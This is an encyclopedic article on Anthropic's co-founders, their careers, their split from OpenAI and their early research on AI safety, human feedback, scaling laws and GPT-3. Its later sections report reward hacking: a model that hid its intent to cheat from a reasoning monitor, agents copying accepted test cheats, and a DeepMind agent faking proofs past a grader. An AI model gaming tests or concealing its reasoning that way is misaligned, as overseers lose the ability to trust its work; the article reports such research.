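# Anthropic's co-founders: their careers and research before 2021

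## The founders, their careers before 2021 and their jobs at Anthropic

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company that develops the Claude family of language models. People who had just left OpenAI, the company behind GPT-3 and later ChatGPT, founded it in January 2021. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed before first selling shares to the public, identifies seven of them as co-founders: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. Ben Mann, who also belonged to the original group, is often called a co-founder too. At OpenAI, the group had built large language models, studied AI safety and worked on AI policy, and they had published much of that work before Anthropic existed.

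Most of the research concerned neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, and engineers usually give its size as its parameter count. A language model is a neural network that computes the probability of each possible next token in a text, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Training starts from random parameters. A program repeatedly runs text through the network, scores the predictions, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that improves the score. Researchers call this score the loss, and a lower loss is better. For one token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. It is about 0.69 if that probability was one in two and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic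 operations in training, and it rises with both the size of the model and the amount of text.

### Seven careers

Few of the seven founders trained in computer science. They include three people with doctorates, a former journalist and a college dropout, according to Kevin Dugan of the Wall Street Journal, whose profile Bilanz published in German as *Die sieben Anthropic-Gründer, die kurz davor stehen, Multimilliardäre zu werden* (2026).

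Dario Amodei, born in 1983, began as a physicist. He started college at Caltech, finished at Stanford in 2006, and then went to Princeton for a doctorate. According to The Week's *Anthropic’s multibillionaire founders* (2026), he switched from physics to biology there after his father's death. His 2011 thesis was about how to record from many cells at once in networks of living neurons and how to interpret what they do together. He then studied cancer cells as a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford's medical school. His first job in AI was at Baidu, the Chinese search company, from November 2014 to October 2015. He then joined Google Brain, Google's neural network research group, and in 2016 he co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which set out practical research problems in the field.

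He moved to OpenAI the same year. He led a safety team and a team that studied scaling laws, and rose to vice president of research. When OpenAI announced his departure, it credited him with helping to build GPT-2 and GPT-3 and with setting the direction of research jointly with Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders (OpenAI, 2020). The company said in one paragraph that he had worked there for "nearly five years" and in another for four and a half, so he probably arrived in mid-2016.

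His sister Daniela, four years younger, had a background in management. She studied English literature, worked in politics, and joined the payments company Stripe in 2013. In 2018 she moved to OpenAI, where she took charge of a growing number of technical teams. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) gives her title there as vice president of safety and policy.

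Kaplan and McCandlish are theoretical physicists. Kaplan earned his doctorate at Harvard and became a professor at Johns Hopkins University, where he worked on quantum gravity. Neuronfeed's *Jared Kaplan*, an entry in an online directory of people in AI, also lists postdoctoral posts at Stanford and at SLAC, a nearby accelerator laboratory, and dates his arrival at OpenAI to 2019. McCandlish studied mathematics and physics at Brandeis and earned his doctorate at Stanford. Neuronfeed's *Sam McCandlish* lists him as a research lead at OpenAI from 2018 to 2020. Both worked on the January 2020 paper that introduced scaling laws for language models, which are formulas that predict a model's loss from its size, training data or training compute.

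Brown is the engineer of the group. He has a master's degree from MIT that combined computer science with brain and cognitive sciences, and he worked at start-ups, Google Brain and OpenAI. According to Neuronfeed's *Tom Brown*, he was lead engineer on GPT-3 at OpenAI. He is also first author of the GPT-3 paper.

Olah left college early and has no university degree. He became known for explaining neural networks in essays and diagrams, first on his own blog and then at Google Brain. In 2017 he co-founded Distill, a peer-reviewed online journal for clear writing about machine learning. He moved to OpenAI in 2018. According to Neuronfeed's *Chris Olah*, he led research there on interpretability, the study of what the internal parts of a network compute. His team published its articles on "circuits" during those years.

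Clark, who is British, reported on computing and AI for The Register and then for Bloomberg. In 2016 he joined OpenAI to run strategy and communications, and he later became its policy director. During those years he also helped steer the AI Index, Stanford's annual statistical report on AI.

### From OpenAI posts to Anthropic titles

Anthropic gave out few titles at the start. When it announced its first large round of investment in May 2021, Anthropic (2021) named Dario Amodei as chief executive and Daniela Amodei as president, but described the rest as a team and listed its earlier research. Accounts in which the other five hold senior titles "since 2021" may therefore be assigning later jobs to the first year.

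McCandlish, whom most current lists call Chief Architect, was chief technology officer until Anthropic hired Rahul Patil from Stripe for that post. In announcing the hire, Anthropic said McCandlish would continue to lead pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. He would also take on research productivity and the infrastructure for reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. Neuronfeed dates the change to October 2025 and adds that McCandlish had also been Chief Science Officer at some point, a title Kaplan now holds.

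| Person | Post at OpenAI | First job at Anthropic (2021) | Job in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dario Amodei | Vice president of research | Chief executive | Chief executive, board member |
| Daniela Amodei | Vice president of safety and policy | President | President, chair of the board |
| Tom Brown | Lead engineer on GPT-3 | No title announced | Chief Compute Officer |
| Jack Clark | Policy director | No title announced | Policy; head of the Anthropic Institute |
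| Jared Kaplan | Researcher on scaling laws | No title announced | Chief Science Officer |
| Sam McCandlish | Research lead | No title announced; later chief technology officer | Chief Architect |
| Chris Olah | Head of interpretability research | No title announced | Head of interpretability research |

Some entries are better supported than others. The Amodeis' jobs at both dates come from Anthropic's announcement and prospectus, and McCandlish's move comes from the company's notice about Patil. Brown's and Kaplan's 2026 titles come from Komo, a business directory whose undated page describes changes from early 2026. Directories make mistakes. Neuronfeed, for instance, lists Daniela Amodei as a former vice president of operations at OpenAI, but AI Business, writing within six months of her departure, gave her title as vice president of safety and policy. Kaplan has also been Anthropic's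 Responsible Scaling Officer since October 2024, the executive who oversees safety assessments before each model release.

### Seven founders or eight

Ben Mann worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI and has been at Anthropic since its founding in January 2021. He now leads Anthropic Labs, the company's experimental arm, with Mike Krieger, a co-founder of Instagram. Documents differ on whether Mann is a co-founder of Anthropic. In a footnote on page 248 of its prospectus, Anthropic wrote that he is "often referred to as a co-founder" but that the prospectus's other mentions of co-founders do not include him. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) quotes the footnote at length.

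The distinction matters because of how Anthropic arranged its shares. A company called the Founder LLC holds a single Class F share, which pays nothing but carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders. The share does not control everything, because a separate trust chooses the majority of the board. The seven are the members of the Founder LLC and decide how to cast its votes, while Mann is not a member.

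Outside the prospectus, Anthropic has been inconsistent about whether it has seven co-founders or eight. Dario Amodei spoke of seven at a Bloomberg event in 2024, and in December of that year the company released a video of seven people talking as its co-founders. Yet when it opened its Singapore office on 14 October 2026, less than two weeks before it filed the prospectus, the company referred to "cofounder Ben Mann". After Zara Stone of the San Francisco Standard reported the omission, a spokesperson told her that Mann's role had not changed and that "it's still fair to refer to him as a cofounder". Nothing in the footnote contradicts that. Seven people share a legal power that Anthropic created in 2026, but eight is a reasonable count of those who have used the title of co-founder with the company's approval.

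Neither number is the size of the group that left OpenAI. AI Business counted the two Amodeis and at least nine other former OpenAI employees at the new company by June 2021. Sources also give different dates. Fortune (2026) puts the founding in 2020. Dina says Mann left OpenAI in 2021, while Palazzolo, who covers AI for The Information, says all seven co-founders left in 2020. The resignations became public in the last days of December 2020 and the company dates its founding to January 2021, so most of these differences are only a few weeks.

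### Leaving OpenAI

OpenAI announced the departures on 29 December 2020, naming only Dario Amodei. It said that he and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" were planning a project that would probably do less product development and more research. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wished them well and said he looked forward to working with them. In remarks to staff that OpenAI quoted, Amodei thanked Altman and said that everyone shared the goal of safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. Neither man mentioned a quarrel. But the statement did show the two sides moving apart, because OpenAI also put one executive, Mira Murati, in charge of research, product and partnerships to tie research and safety more closely to what it sold.

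Journalists have since given more reasons. Fortune cites safety, commercialization and Altman's leadership style. A Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima says the concern about safety was real but that personal hurt also played a part. According to The Decoder's timeline of the Journal's reporting, Amodei repeatedly felt sidelined in 2019 and 2020, and grievances about status deepened the rift.

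Dario Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in November 2024 that he had not left OpenAI because of its deal with Microsoft or because he objected to selling AI, and pointed out that he had been involved in commercializing GPT-3. He said his concern was how a company does such things, and that it was futile to keep arguing with someone else's vision when he could pursue his own with people he trusted. In a 2025 interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, he said that the leaders of an AI company must be trustworthy and sincere, and that working for people who are not means contributing to something bad.

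Kevin Roose gives the most detailed account. He interviewed more than 150 people and obtained internal emails and messages for a book on the AI industry, and he published part of the story in The Atlantic in September 2026. Two Chinese articles retell his at length: 龙's *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, for the financial news site Wallstreetcn, and *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026), by the technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). They agree on the outline but differ on some details. For example, one says Daniela Amodei described Anthropic's growth as a disaster of success, while the other attributes the phrase to Clark.

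In 2017, Elon Musk was withdrawing from OpenAI and the organisation needed money. Its president, Greg Brockman, and Sutskever worked on a proposal they called the Countries plan. 龙 describes it as an auction in which governments would bid for rights to OpenAI's future AGI. In 量子位's version, it started as an international consortium and became a contest for early access among states, including China and Russia. Amodei wrote to the executives that December that the plan would feed an arms race and destroy OpenAI's moral standing. OpenAI told The Atlantic that it had briefly considered becoming an international collaboration but had never considered selling AGI to any country. The plan lapsed once Microsoft invested.

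Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI in 2019 led to the next dispute. OpenAI had promised in its charter that if a safety-minded project came close to AGI before it did, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The most likely way to keep that promise was a merger or a sale, and Amodei wanted the contract to say that Microsoft could not block one. The contract did not say this, and Amodei concluded that Altman had either conceded the point or never raised it, and had then misled him. Altman says he does not remember the dispute.

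In 2020, OpenAI was preparing to open GPT-3 to outside customers. Amodei, worried about misuse, asked Altman who had access, received a list, and later found a longer one. Altman also proposed letting the rapper Kanye West try the model early, while West was behaving erratically in public, but Clark stopped it.

The disagreement about safety and the loss of trust are hard to separate in the disputes over the customer list and the contract. An unvetted customer is a safety problem, and if Altman knew of the longer list and kept quiet, that was also deception. Nobody deceived Amodei about the Countries plan. He knew about it and argued against it in writing because he thought it was dangerous and wrong. The slights over status that the Wall Street Journal describes need not reflect a disagreement about safety, since a person can feel passed over by colleagues who share his views on it.

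Amodei's terms for staying suggest that by the end he cared more about control over decisions than about any particular policy. He asked for the safety team to be able to veto new product launches, rather than for policy changes such as slower releases or stricter checks on customers. In 2019 he had already written to colleagues that commercial pressure might well undo whatever safety progress OpenAI made, and promises from Altman could not have settled that worry. According to 龙, he expected a refusal and hoped to push Altman into a compromise. Some people at OpenAI saw the demand as a grab for control in the name of safety. One former colleague recalled that Amodei used to declare a course of action morally right, which made it awkward for anyone to argue. These accounts come mostly from people who had taken sides, and only the participants' private messages could show whether he would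 have stayed had Altman accepted.

In 2019, when Amodei was thinking of moving to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, Kaplan suggested that those who cared most about safety should start a company instead. In 2020 the seven founders set up a private chat channel named BATNA, a negotiator's term for the best option if talks fail. After the talks failed, they hired lawyers and agreed terms with OpenAI. They could recruit its staff for a few weeks but then had to stop for a year, and they could take some internal research documents with them. Both sides promised not to disparage each other in public. If Roose is right about that clause, the friendly statement of 29 December is weak evidence of how the two sides felt.

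At the staff meeting in December where Amodei announced the departures, Clark typed "I love you all" into the chat. Moments later, OpenAI cut off all seven and locked their laptops. They held their first meeting as a company a few hours afterwards, without computers, data or a settled name. They had wanted to call it Sparrow Systems, but someone else owned the web address. They planned a research laboratory of about 50 people. By the end of May 2021 they had raised $124 million from investors, and Anthropic had introduced itself by listing its team's earlier work, including GPT-3, scaling laws, interpretability, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and learning from human preferences.

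## Safety research from 2016 to 2020: "Concrete Problems" and learning from human feedback

The earliest of those works, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, June 2016), is a research agenda describing five safety problems that researchers could already study in existing machine learning systems. Dario Amodei and Olah, both then at Google Brain, were equal first authors. Paul Christiano, one of their four co-authors, later led the 2017 work on learning from human feedback. Jared Kaplan, then an academic physicist, is thanked in the acknowledgements for discussions.

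### Five problems and a cleaning robot

The agenda was about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour caused by poor design. Amodei and colleagues traced accidents to three sources. The designer may write down the wrong objective, so that even a system that learns perfectly does harm. The designer may know the right objective but find it impractical to check often, so the system has to extrapolate from a few checks. Or the objective may be right, but the system behaves badly because it is still learning or because its training did not prepare it for the situations it encounters. "Concrete Problems" illustrates the five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

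| Source of the accident | Problem | What the cleaning robot might do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong objective | Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean |
| Wrong objective | Reward hacking | Switch off its own vision so that it finds no mess |
| Objective too costly to check | Scalable oversight | Throw away a stray phone as if it were a sweet wrapper, because it cannot ask about every object |
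| Bad behaviour from learning | Safe exploration | Try out a new way of mopping and put a wet mop in an electrical socket |
| Bad behaviour from learning | Distributional shift | Use harsh factory cleaning materials in an office |

Reward hacking means scoring well on the objective as written while defeating its purpose. It can happen even when the measure looks sensible. A designer might reward a cleaning robot for using bleach, because cleaning well takes a lot of it, and the robot could then pour the bleach down the drain. Real cases already existed in 2016. In one, an evolutionary algorithm was supposed to design a circuit that kept time, but instead produced a radio that picked up a regular signal from a nearby computer.

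Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising a system whose behaviour is too time-consuming or difficult for people to check each time. The office's owner might need hours to judge the robot's work, so training has to rely on something quicker, such as whether any dirt is visible. Quick checks can lead to reward hacking, because a robot can hide dirt more easily than remove it. One remedy Amodei and colleagues suggested was to train a second model to predict the slower judgement, and to use its predictions when nobody had time to judge.

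"Concrete Problems" openly discusses how its own proposals could fail, including those for limiting side effects. Suppose a robot earns reward only for moving a box across a room. It will probably knock over a vase in its path. The designer could add a penalty for broken vases, but nobody can list everything a robot might damage. A more general idea is to penalise change itself. Let s₀ be the state of the room at the start, s the state now, and d(s, s₀) the distance between them. The robot's score is then its task reward minus a penalty that grows with d(s, s₀).

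With this penalty, breaking the vase lowers the robot's score, but so does every other difference from the starting state, including those caused by others or by natural processes. The robot therefore has a reason to resist all change. If a person starts to move a chair, for example, the robot can protect its score by stopping the person or by putting the chair back afterward.

A better version of the penalty compares the room with how it would have looked had the robot done nothing. The person would have moved the chair anyway, so the robot is no longer penalized for that. But "doing nothing" is hard to define, since a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it. The designer also has to choose how to measure the difference between the two states of the room, which can determine whether a spinning fan counts as constant change or no change. Amodei and colleagues did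 not resolve these difficulties, but they suggested simple experiments, such as training an agent to move a block through a room full of vases it has not been told to avoid.

### Why start with accidents

Much of the public discussion in 2016 was about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and what it might do with a badly specified goal. Amodei and colleagues thought such scenarios tended to make discussion of accidents speculative and imprecise, and that researchers could discuss accidents productively without them. They preferred problems that anyone could test with existing methods, and they expected the same problems to become more important as AI systems gained autonomy. Their argument depends on this continuity, because practice on cleaning robots and video games helps much less if very capable systems fail in entirely new ways.

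The agenda can be criticized for leaving out misuse, though the omission was deliberate. It listed "abuse" among related problems that deserved urgent work, and a footnote gave the example of a criminal who trains a "smart hacker" system to break into a website. Early records also suggest that accidents were more common. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), who call the 2016 agenda a landmark in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, reviewed the 92 incidents then in a public database and found some malicious intent in only eight. But those systems could do fairly little for a criminal. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) discuss accidents and misuse together because the potential for both grows as assistants become more autonomous. Leaving out misuse was a reasonable way to limit the scope of one paper, but a company that sells AI to the public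 has to address it.

The agenda also has no separate entry for models that hide their aims, though it touches on the possibility. Amodei and colleagues proposed "trip wires", deliberate weaknesses that would expose a cheating agent, and warned that a sufficiently capable agent might recognise them and cause harm less visibly. The omission is defensible, because the list was meant for immediate experiments and nobody in 2016 had a system on which to test this.

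Later work also suggests that two problems on the list, reward hacking and weak oversight, can lead to concealment. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Baker and colleagues penalised a model whenever a monitor found plans to cheat in its written reasoning. Under strong training pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped writing down its intention to do so.

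### Training on people's choices

A year later, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) turned the agenda's proposal to predict judgements that take too much human time to collect into a working method. The paper came from a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind, and its co-authors included Tom Brown and Dario Amodei. The aim was to train agents on tasks that a person can recognise when done well but cannot define in a formula or demonstrate. People could in principle score everything the agent does, but reinforcement learning can take thousands of hours of practice, which is too much for people to watch in full.

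Their method runs three processes at the same time:

1. The agent acts in its environment, and a program cuts short clips from the recording.
2. A person watches two clips, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one. The person can also call them equal or decline to compare them.
3. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. The agent then trains on the reward that this network predicts, and its new behaviour supplies the next clips.

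The reward model gives each moment of a clip a number, and the sum over the clip is its total reward R. The model converts the totals for clips A and B into a probability that a person will prefer A:

P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / [exp R(A) + exp R(B)]

The probability is 0.5 if the totals are equal, about 0.73 if A is ahead by 1, and about 0.95 if A is ahead by 3. Chess ratings work similarly, using the gap between two players' ratings to predict who will win. Training adjusts the reward model to lower its loss, as with a language model, except that the reward model predicts the person's choice instead of the next token. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because they make some mistakes even when the right answer is obvious.

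In the best-known demonstration, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat. Nobody had a good formula for a backflip, but people can easily see which of two clips looks more like one. The robot learned from 900 of these comparisons, made in less than an hour. The researchers made the comparisons themselves, so the result doesn't show that untrained people could teach the same thing.

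Most of their other experiments used contractors. On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons per task performed nearly as well as agents that received the true reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons per game, were more mixed. On the driving game Enduro, human feedback beat the standard training method because people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars. On Q*bert, the agent never got past the first level. The method was cheap. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing.

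An agent can still hack a learned reward. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the start of training, the reward model had no training data on the situations that the agent reached later. In Pong, a simple table-tennis game, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and they repeated the same rally endlessly. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people have to keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

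### From robots to language models

Two years later, an OpenAI team that again included Brown and Dario Amodei applied the method to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). The team started from a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Labellers chose the best of four possible continuations of a text, and a reward model learned from their choices.

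The team added a penalty to keep the language model from producing nonsense that scored well. For each output, training used r − β × log(p_new / p_old), where r is the reward, p_new and p_old are the probabilities that the tuned and original models give to that output, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty grows as the tuned model becomes more likely to produce text that the original would rarely have written. Without it, a model trained to write cheerful prose produced ungrammatical strings of happy words.

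With the penalty, 5,000 comparisons were enough to change the style of the writing. Labellers preferred the tuned model's text to the original's 88% of the time when the goal was cheerfulness and 86% when it was vivid description.

Summaries were harder. After 60,000 comparisons, the model had become what Ziegler and colleagues called a "smart copier". It copied whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles, and skipped greetings and other preamble. Labellers preferred its summaries to ones written by people in 96% of cases for Reddit posts and 84% for news, but they slightly preferred an even cruder method that copied the first three sentences of the source.

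Copying usually kept the summaries accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind and found 26 accurate for Reddit and 29 for news, compared with six of 30 for the original model on both. They had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, which partly explains the outcome but not why labellers preferred copies to good human summaries. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labellers checked mainly for copying because it was a fast way to confirm accuracy. If so, in the terms of the 2016 agenda, the real objective was hard to check and the model learned the easier substitute that labellers used.

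The project also had an accident when a coding error reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty. Training therefore pushed the model towards whatever labellers rated worst while keeping its sentences fluent. Labellers had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon produced nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished.

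### Anthropic's first alignment paper

Anthropic took up this research in its first year. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) set out to build a general text assistant that was "helpful, honest, and harmless". Six of the seven founders and Ben Mann are among the paper's 22 authors, and Daniela Amodei appears in the acknowledgements. Kaplan conceived and led the project, McCandlish led the basic training of the models, and Brown led the engineering. Dario Amodei, Olah and Clark gave advice. Amanda Askell, who was not a founder, came up with the three-part definition.

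The team trained seven language models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters to see how each technique's effects changed with size. The simplest technique was a prompt, placed before the user's question, that contained 14 invented conversations with a polite and accurate assistant. The prompt improved results on about 200 test questions the team had written, and larger models gained more. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, yet larger models with the prompt also did better on the questions about harm. The prompt made small models worse at programming but slightly improved the two largest.

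The main experiment compared ways of learning from good and bad examples. Imitation learning trains a model only on the good ones, while preference modelling trains it on both and teaches it to score the good ones higher. Askell and colleagues took the loss for preference modelling, log(1 + exp(r_bad − r_good)), directly from the 2017 work, where it was used in the backflip experiment.

Preference modelling did much better than imitation on tasks where quality comes in degrees, such as writing summaries, and its lead often grew with model size. The two did about equally well on tasks where an answer is either right or wrong, such as writing code that must pass tests. A likely reason is that imitation must either discard all but the best examples or copy mediocre ones, while a preference model learns from the whole range. The result gave Anthropic a reason to invest in human feedback, although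 the team did not yet use its preference models to train an assistant by reinforcement learning.

The project also ran into the oversight problem. Contractors compared about 6,000 pairs of answers, and their preference for larger models rose steadily up to 13 billion parameters but barely rose after that. Askell and colleagues thought that the 52-billion-parameter model was better, but that the contractors, who had brief instructions and a reason to work fast, could not tell the difference.

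Some researchers think that aligning extremely capable AI will be a different kind of problem. Askell and colleagues shared the concern, but their approach was similar to the 2016 agenda's. They proposed to solve the problem for current models first, then study how well the solution works as models grow. If they kept failing, they would at least have found the hardest parts of the problem and a strong argument for more caution.

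A year later, *Constitutional AI* (2022) replaced people's judgements about harmful answers with those of an AI model guided by a short list of written principles. One stated aim was to scale supervision by having AI systems help supervise other AI systems.

### Reward hacking in 2026

Reward hacking remains unsolved, and it can lead to worse behaviour. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that language models that learned to hack rewards in the company's own training environments also began to misbehave in unrelated situations. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, follows up on this finding.

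Vaid, who still cites the 2016 agenda to define reward hacking, tested whether AI agents learn the behavior from one another. The agents had to solve programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade cheating on the tests, and agents could report the fault instead. Among agents built on one OpenAI model, 7% cheated when working alone, and 94% cheated when they could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record.

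Cheating spread even when it was caught. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model that Vaid tested, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Anthropic's training may partly explain this, but not every Claude model behaves this way. Vaid cites an experiment by Hu and colleagues in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

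Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, published in September 2026, describes a case that nobody planted. A group of Google DeepMind agents was working on mathematical proofs, which an automatic grader checked. One agent discovered that redefining the symbols in a theorem could make an unproven conjecture trivially true without changing its text. The agent saved the trick as a breakthrough, and the group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, so agents looking there for good technique found the false proofs instead.

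## Scaling laws and GPT-3

The people at OpenAI who studied how to train models safely were also finding out how to make them more capable. Dario Amodei set out the main idea in an internal memo, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which he later described to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026). He argued that clever new techniques matter much less than a few basic ingredients. He recalled listing seven: the amount of compute, the amount of data, the quality and breadth of the data, the length of training, an objective that still works at very large scale, and two technical conditions that keep the calculations stable. The memo was not specifically about language models, since the objective could be predicting text or reaching a goal by trial and error.

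Amodei dates the memo to 2017 but also remembers that GPT-1 had just come out. OpenAI released GPT-1 in June 2018, so one of these recollections is slightly off.

In May 2018, Amodei and his colleague Danny Hernandez published an analysis called "AI and Compute". They estimated that the compute used in the largest AI training runs had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. They did not measure how much the added compute improved the models.

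### Three power laws

In *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018), McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei studied the narrower question of how large a training batch can usefully be. A batch is the data that a program runs through a network before each adjustment of the parameters. A small batch gives a noisy estimate of how to adjust the parameters. A larger one averages out the noise, so training needs fewer steps, but beyond a certain size the extra data is mostly wasted. They found they could predict this limit, to the right order of magnitude, by measuring the noise. The limit ranged from 20 examples on a simple image task to more than 10 million on the hardest tasks.

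In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, published just over a year later, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) measured how a language model's loss changes with scale. They trained many Transformers, the type of network behind most modern language models, on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They varied the number of parameters, the amounts of text and compute, and the shape of the network, and used the 2018 results to correct for inefficient batch sizes.

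| What grows | Range | Exponent | Fall in loss for ten times more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters | 768 to 1.5 billion | 0.076 | 16% |
| Training text | 22 million to 23 billion tokens | 0.095 | 20% |
| Training compute | About a 100-million-fold range | 0.050 | 11% |

All three relationships are power laws, which means that the loss falls by a fixed percentage with every tenfold increase. For parameters, the formula is L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076, where L is the loss and N is the number of parameters. A tenfold increase in N multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84, so the loss falls from about 2.83 for a model with 100 million parameters to 2.38 for one with a billion. The probability that the model typically gives to the correct next token rises from about 6% to 9%. Halving the loss takes roughly 9,000 times as many parameters.

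Each law holds only while the other two quantities are plentiful. A huge model trained on too little text, for example, soon stops improving. The shape of the network hardly mattered, which fits Amodei's view that cleverness matters little. A network with six very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how a laboratory should divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and training text. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so with the same compute, a larger model must train on less text. They found that the best model size grows as compute to the power of 0.73. By this rule, a laboratory with ten times the compute should make its model about 5.4 times as large but train it on only 1.9 times as much text. It should also stop training when the loss is still about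 10% above its eventual level.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this advice seems to contradict the exponents, because the loss falls faster with more text than with more parameters. But the exponent for text comes from models trained on a limited amount of text until they stopped improving, while the advice comes from learning curves. In those curves, the part of the loss due to too little training shrinks by about 83% when models train for ten times as many steps. Once that part is small, a larger model helps more than further training.

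Kaplan and colleagues compared their laws to the ideal gas law, which describes a gas without tracking its individual molecules. However, they had no theory to derive their laws from, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still describes the reason for the pattern as unclear. They also calculated that their laws must eventually fail, because at around a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten, the compute law predicts a lower loss than the law for the amount of training text allows.

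Amodei has told the Council on Foreign Relations that he and his future co-founders were "among the first" to recognise scaling laws, in 2019 and 2020. That is fair, though Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu, Amodei's former employer, had published power laws for several kinds of task in 2017. Kaplan and colleagues cited that work as perhaps the closest to their own. Their 2020 paper covered a far wider range of sizes and gave laboratories guidance on allocating their compute.

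### What GPT-3 could do

Four months later, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested the same laws at a much larger scale with GPT-3, which they described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. The model had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. They trained it on about 300 billion tokens, mostly from web pages, using about 3.1 × 10²³ operations. They also trained seven smaller models to see whether the loss would keep following the predicted curve. It did so over a further hundredfold increase in compute, with only a slight deviation.

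Developers at the time usually adapted a language model to each new task by training it further on thousands of examples. Brown and colleagues left the parameters alone and put a few examples in the prompt instead, which they called few-shot learning. One of their tests was to remove stray symbols from words. A short prompt for it might look like this:

```
b!o.t/t l.e = bottle
g/a r!d.e.n = garden
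w.i!n/d o.w =
```

A model that has picked up the pattern will continue with "window". GPT-3 improved considerably on this test and most others as the number of examples grew.

| Test | No examples | One example | Several examples | Best earlier result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Removing stray symbols | 8.3% | 45.4% | 67.2% | New test |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% | 68.0% |
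| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 76.2% | 72.5% | 86.4% | 68.0% |
| Questions from web searches (Natural Questions) | 14.6% | 23.0% | 29.9% | 44.5% |

The symbol test is the best evidence that the model was learning from the prompt, because puzzles like these are unlikely to appear in ordinary text. The trivia result is impressive because GPT-3, unlike the earlier system, had no special training for the task and could not look up documents.

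The models' arithmetic improved abruptly with size. GPT-3 solved 80% of three-digit additions, while the next largest model, with 13 billion parameters, solved fewer than 10%. Memorization cannot explain much of this, since the team found only 17 of the 2,000 test problems in the training text. Kaplan and colleagues had warned in January that a smoothly falling loss might hide sudden changes in ability.

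People also struggled to recognise GPT-3's writing. In a test with short news articles, participants correctly told its articles from human-written ones 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They were right 86% of the time when the articles came from a deliberately bad model.

GPT-3 still failed at some simple tasks, such as spelling a word backwards. A programming error had also left some test questions in its training text, and the team could not afford to retrain it. Brown and colleagues checked whether this had affected its scores and judged the effect small on most tests.

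Many researchers had expected returns to diminish well before this size. The essayist Gwern wrote in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that the result surprised him too. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that workshop participants found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from a larger model and more text.

### Who did what

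Five of the seven co-founders, and Ben Mann, are among the 31 authors of the GPT-3 paper. Daniela Amodei and Olah are not. A statement at the end of the paper sets out each person's part:

- Dario Amodei designed and led the research, and worked on the training software and experiments himself.
- Brown and Mann helped build the large models and the systems for training them, and ran training experiments. Mann also collected and filtered the text with Alec Radford.
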